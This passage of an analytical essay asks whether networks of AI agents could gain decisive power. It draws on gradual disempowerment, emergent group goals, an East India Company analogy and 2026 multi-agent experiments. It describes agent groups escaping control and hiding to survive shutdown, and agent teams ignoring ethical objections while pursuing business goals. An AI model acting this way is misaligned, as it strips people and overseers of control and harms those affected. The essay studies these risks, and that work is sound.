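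How quickly competition removes human influence depends on how much a firm loses by preserving it. Suppose that firms which ignore human interests start with 1% of the economy and grow at a yearly rate g₁, while all other firms grow at g₂. After t years, the size of the first group relative to the second is

(1/99) × ((1 + g₁) / (1 + g₂))^t

The first group needs about 500 years to reach half of the economy if the rates are 10% and 9%, but only about 28 years if they are 30% and 10%.

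Critch's story is most plausible in industries where speed decides who wins. One objection to it is that the difference in growth should be small, because keeping people fed and safe would cost a rich automated economy very little. But firms may lose much more from delay than from the cost of looking after people. A firm that waits for human approval could take days over a deal that an automated rival closes in seconds.

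### When economies and states stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. It may matter even more that economies and governments depend on people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US economic output, and about 60% of output goes to pay for labour, so the economy consists largely of people producing things for people. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and the officials could refuse an order. Governments funded by oil revenue instead of taxes can be less responsive to their citizens.

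AI could end this dependence on people without anyone intending it. Companies replace staff with AI and armies adopt autonomous weapons because their rivals do. As people earn less, the economy produces less for them, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to them.

Some remedies would only move the problem. If the state supports everyone who has lost a job, people will depend on a government that no longer needs them. Companies can also use their growing profits to lobby against limits and change public opinion.

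All this could happen while every AI system does what its operator asked, with no shared aim and no messages between copies. In the milder outcome, people stay prosperous but have less and less say in what happens. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A long slowdown halfway through would give people time to respond.

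### What a group might have that its members lack

In any of these accounts, the AI systems together would have to become very capable, but no single system would have to. *Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev and colleagues, describes two ways a patchwork of narrower agents could become generally intelligent. Skills might accumulate slowly as more specialists join, or someone might introduce an orchestrator that assigns tasks much better, suddenly making the existing skills more useful. The patchwork might not need an orchestrator if agents can find and hire one another.

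Either way, people might not recognise the change at once, because there would be no single system to test. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that routinely solve problems none of their members could solve alone, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. People could also be part of the network, doing narrow jobs for AI agents that set the objectives.

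A group of AI systems can be capable without having a goal of its own, so *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) treats emergent capabilities and emergent goals separately. Three narrow programs that plan research, predict the properties of molecules and synthesise chemicals might together be able to design a dangerous compound, which would be an emergent capability. The paper's example of an emergent goal is a set of moderation bots on a social network. Each bot only increases engagement or filters out unwanted posts, but their combined decisions steadily shift users' political views.

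Hammond and colleagues say a group has a goal only if this helps predict what the group will do, as when a termite colony builds a mound. In February 2025 they knew of no example of collective agency among advanced AI agents. The network of July 2026 comes closer, but its goal did not emerge from the group, because each agent was already trying to get a good score before it found the others.

### The East India Company

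The management researchers Henry Mintzberg and James Waters studied how organisations can follow a course that nobody chose. In *Of Strategies, Deliberate and Emergent* (1985), they treat a strategy as a pattern in a stream of actions. A strategy is deliberate to the extent that people carried out what they intended, and **emergent** to the extent that the pattern arose unintentionally. Most real strategies are mixtures. For example, leaders may set broad limits and let others decide within them, or people may adjust to one another until their actions converge, much as agents on the German wikis converged on terms by copying.

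The English East India Company's conquests in India are a good test of whether an emergent strategy can lead to decisive power. The Company was a trading firm with a royal charter. Its directors in London usually preferred profits to territory because wars were expensive. But a letter from Calcutta took about six months to reach them, so the Company's men in India decided many questions of war and peace themselves.

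Those men had their own reasons to expand. In 1757, Robert Clive defeated the nawab (ruler) of Bengal at Plassey after conspiring with one of the nawab's commanders, who took the throne and made Clive very rich. Company officials also traded privately and claimed an exemption from duties that Indian merchants had to pay. When a later nawab, Mir Qasim, abolished the duties for everyone, the officials lost their advantage, and the dispute led to war. In 1765, after the Company won, the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect Bengal's taxes. The taxes paid for a larger army, which could win more territory to tax.

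Most of the East India Company's soldiers were Indian, and Indian bankers lent it money. Both groups had good reasons of their own to work with it, just as companies and workers today have good reasons to adopt AI. The historian John Seeley concluded in *The Expansion of England* (1883) that Britain had acquired India "blindly".

Seeley's reading fits the early conquests better than the later ones. Parliament declared in 1784 that schemes of conquest in India were against the nation's wishes and policy, but Richard Wellesley, governor-general from 1798 to 1805, set out to make the Company the supreme power there. He conquered Mysore, pressed other rulers to pay for Company troops on their territory, and took land when they could not pay. In 1803, during a war against the Marathas, his forces captured Delhi. The post was so slow that London often learned of his decisions too late to prevent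 them. The cost alarmed the directors, and they welcomed his replacement. His successors gave some territory back but kept Delhi.

If Seeley is right, a network could gain decisive power through many local decisions, and opponents who looked for a master plan would find none. If Wellesley's plan was essential, unplanned growth only supplied the means, which someone had to use deliberately. But that planner may appear late, when it already has an army and a treasury, so even then the early stages do not need a global plan.

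The evidence suggests that the conquest was partly planned. Clive certainly planned the conspiracy before Plassey, but he could hardly have planned what Wellesley did 40 years later. Nobody had a plan for the whole conquest, but people on the spot planned most of its steps, and in the last stages some of them aimed at supremacy.

The case also has limits as a model for AI. The Company was a single organisation with a chain of command, which a population of independent agents might lack. Its men acted alone largely because messages were slow, whereas copies of a model could exchange messages within seconds. The French, Dutch and Danish companies also had ambitious men far from home, but none of them conquered India, so studying only the company that did makes the pattern seem more reliable than it was.

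### Power that nobody holds

The most serious objection to the gradual accounts is that they may not describe a network gaining power. In *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1973), the economist Friedrich Hayek distinguished an organisation, such as a firm or an army, from a spontaneous order, such as a market or a language. People set up an organisation to serve their purposes, whereas a spontaneous order grows out of many people following rules while they pursue their own ends. It therefore has no purpose of its own, even if it helps them achieve theirs.

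Critch's web of automated firms and the economy that Kulveit and colleagues describe are spontaneous orders in this sense. People lose control in both, but the firms and machines that replace them compete with one another and serve no common aim. Even if some copies of a model shared a harmful aim, the process would not ensure that the outcome served it.

An organisation with decisive power could order its members to stop using up a resource they all needed, but no firm in Critch's story could give that order to the rest. The firms would adapt to some obstacles, for example by moving to countries with looser rules, but they would not prepare for a danger to all of them unless some individual firm profited from doing so. Critch declines to call such processes agents because he thinks the label would cause more confusion than it is worth.

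One reply, drawn from Christiano's argument, is that selection can favour whatever gathers power. Competition between organisations in a market sometimes ends with one of them dominating the rest. The East India Company began as one of several rival trading companies in India and ended up ruling most of the country.

Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, applies similar reasoning to groups of AI agents that escape control. Agents with ambitious goals need more help, so they are more likely to recruit others. When people shut such groups down, the most persistent and best hidden ones survive. Anderson calls the evidence from July 2026 mixed. The agents involved mostly looked for others after getting stuck, as the argument predicts, but their goal stayed modest.

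Selection does not always favour greed. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which language models played a repeated game that set individual gain against cooperation, and later generations could inherit successful strategies. Populations of Claude agents cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time throughout. GPT-4 populations started at around 70% and declined, while Gemini populations were often below 60%. What selection favours evidently depends on the dispositions the models start with.

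Another reply is that people's loss of power could be just as final if no single party held it. Someone who can no longer get food or energy is no better off because thousands of competing firms control the supply instead of one network. This is correct, but it doesn't show that a network would gain decisive power. Gradual disempowerment gives a network that power only if selection, or a planner who appears late, brings the scattered control together in that network.

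Opponents of a network with a shared aim can look for its coordinators or its signal, but to stop an unplanned process they would have to change incentives. Kulveit and colleagues suggest, for example, requiring human oversight of critical decisions or taxing AI revenue. No single adversary would be working to defeat these measures, but companies would have good reasons to evade them, and a country that adopted them alone might fall behind.

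### Can a group acquire an aim its members lack?

Two experiments published in 2026 tested whether groups of agents do things that their members would not do alone. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions, from gun control to cats and dogs. The procedure was the same as in De Marzo's earlier experiment on group size, in which each agent saw the others' opinions before choosing its own. The main simulations used 50 copies of one model. The probability that an agent chose the first opinion was close to

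P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

Here m is again the first opinion's lead and β the majority force. The new term, h, is the model's own bias towards one of the opinions. A group can get stuck on the opinion its model disfavours if β is greater than 1 and

|h| < √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

For β = 3, the limit is about 0.43. An agent with a bias just below this limit would choose its preferred opinion about 93% of the time in an evenly divided group. Yet a large group of such agents that started out on the other side could stay there for a very long time.

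More than 60% of the opinion pairs were within the limit for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a small Gemini model and about 30% for GPT-5 Mini. One pair set gender self-identification against classification by biological sex. Groups of Gemma agents that started evenly divided always settled on self-identification, but when 90% of the agents started out favoring biological sex, virtually every group stayed with it. Adding 35 agents that never changed their opinion could also switch a group of 50 to the other opinion, and the group kept that opinion after the experimenters removed the added agents. For the choice between renewable and non-renewable energy, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect.

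"Misalignment" in this experiment means only that a group holds a different opinion from the one it would reach from an even start. The agents only stated opinions, and the experimenters had switched off or minimised reasoning in several of the models. Still, the result shows that a group can keep a position its members would not choose alone, even after the agents that promoted it are gone. But the group does not pursue that position. If someone reset the opinions to an even split, the agents would drift back to the model's own preference.

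In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used tasks closer to real work. They compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicted with ethical behaviour. In ten, a consultancy of agents that emailed one another wrote a proposal for a client. These cases were based on US enforcement actions, such as one against a lender that had raised its profits through discrimination. In the other two, a software team built either a news recommender or a program for deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. A language model graded the proposals against Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models, and the researchers measured the software's performance on test data.

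With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on ethics. For a proposal to help a social media company grow, single agents averaged 6.53 out of 7 on ethics and teams 3.41. Single agents also refused more often, which raised their scores, but about 78% of the overall gap in the consultancy tasks remained when Shen and colleagues left out the refusals. Human raters who read 74 of the proposals found the same pattern. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave single agents an average of 0.72 and teams 0.38.

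The records suggest why. Agents with narrow assignments, such as financial projections, did their part without considering whether the whole proposal was ethical. When other agents raised concerns, their colleagues ignored the emails and later stopped writing to them, so the final proposal came from the agents that had not objected. This was selection on a small scale, and it happened without the team deciding to set ethics aside.

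The effect varied between models. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap (on a scale from 0 to 1) shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis task, but stayed at 0.14 for the news recommender. GPT models showed no consistent gap. Better training of individual models can therefore remove much of the problem, but not reliably. Changing the team's structure mattered much less in a comparison of 90 differently organised consultancies.

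Shen's teams are still far from having their own drive for power. They lost a constraint on a goal that people had given them but did not acquire a new goal, and their work ended when they delivered the proposal or the program. An experiment to detect a sustained drive would have to let a group keep resources from one task to the next, take some away, and see whether the group tried to get them back when nobody had told any member to.
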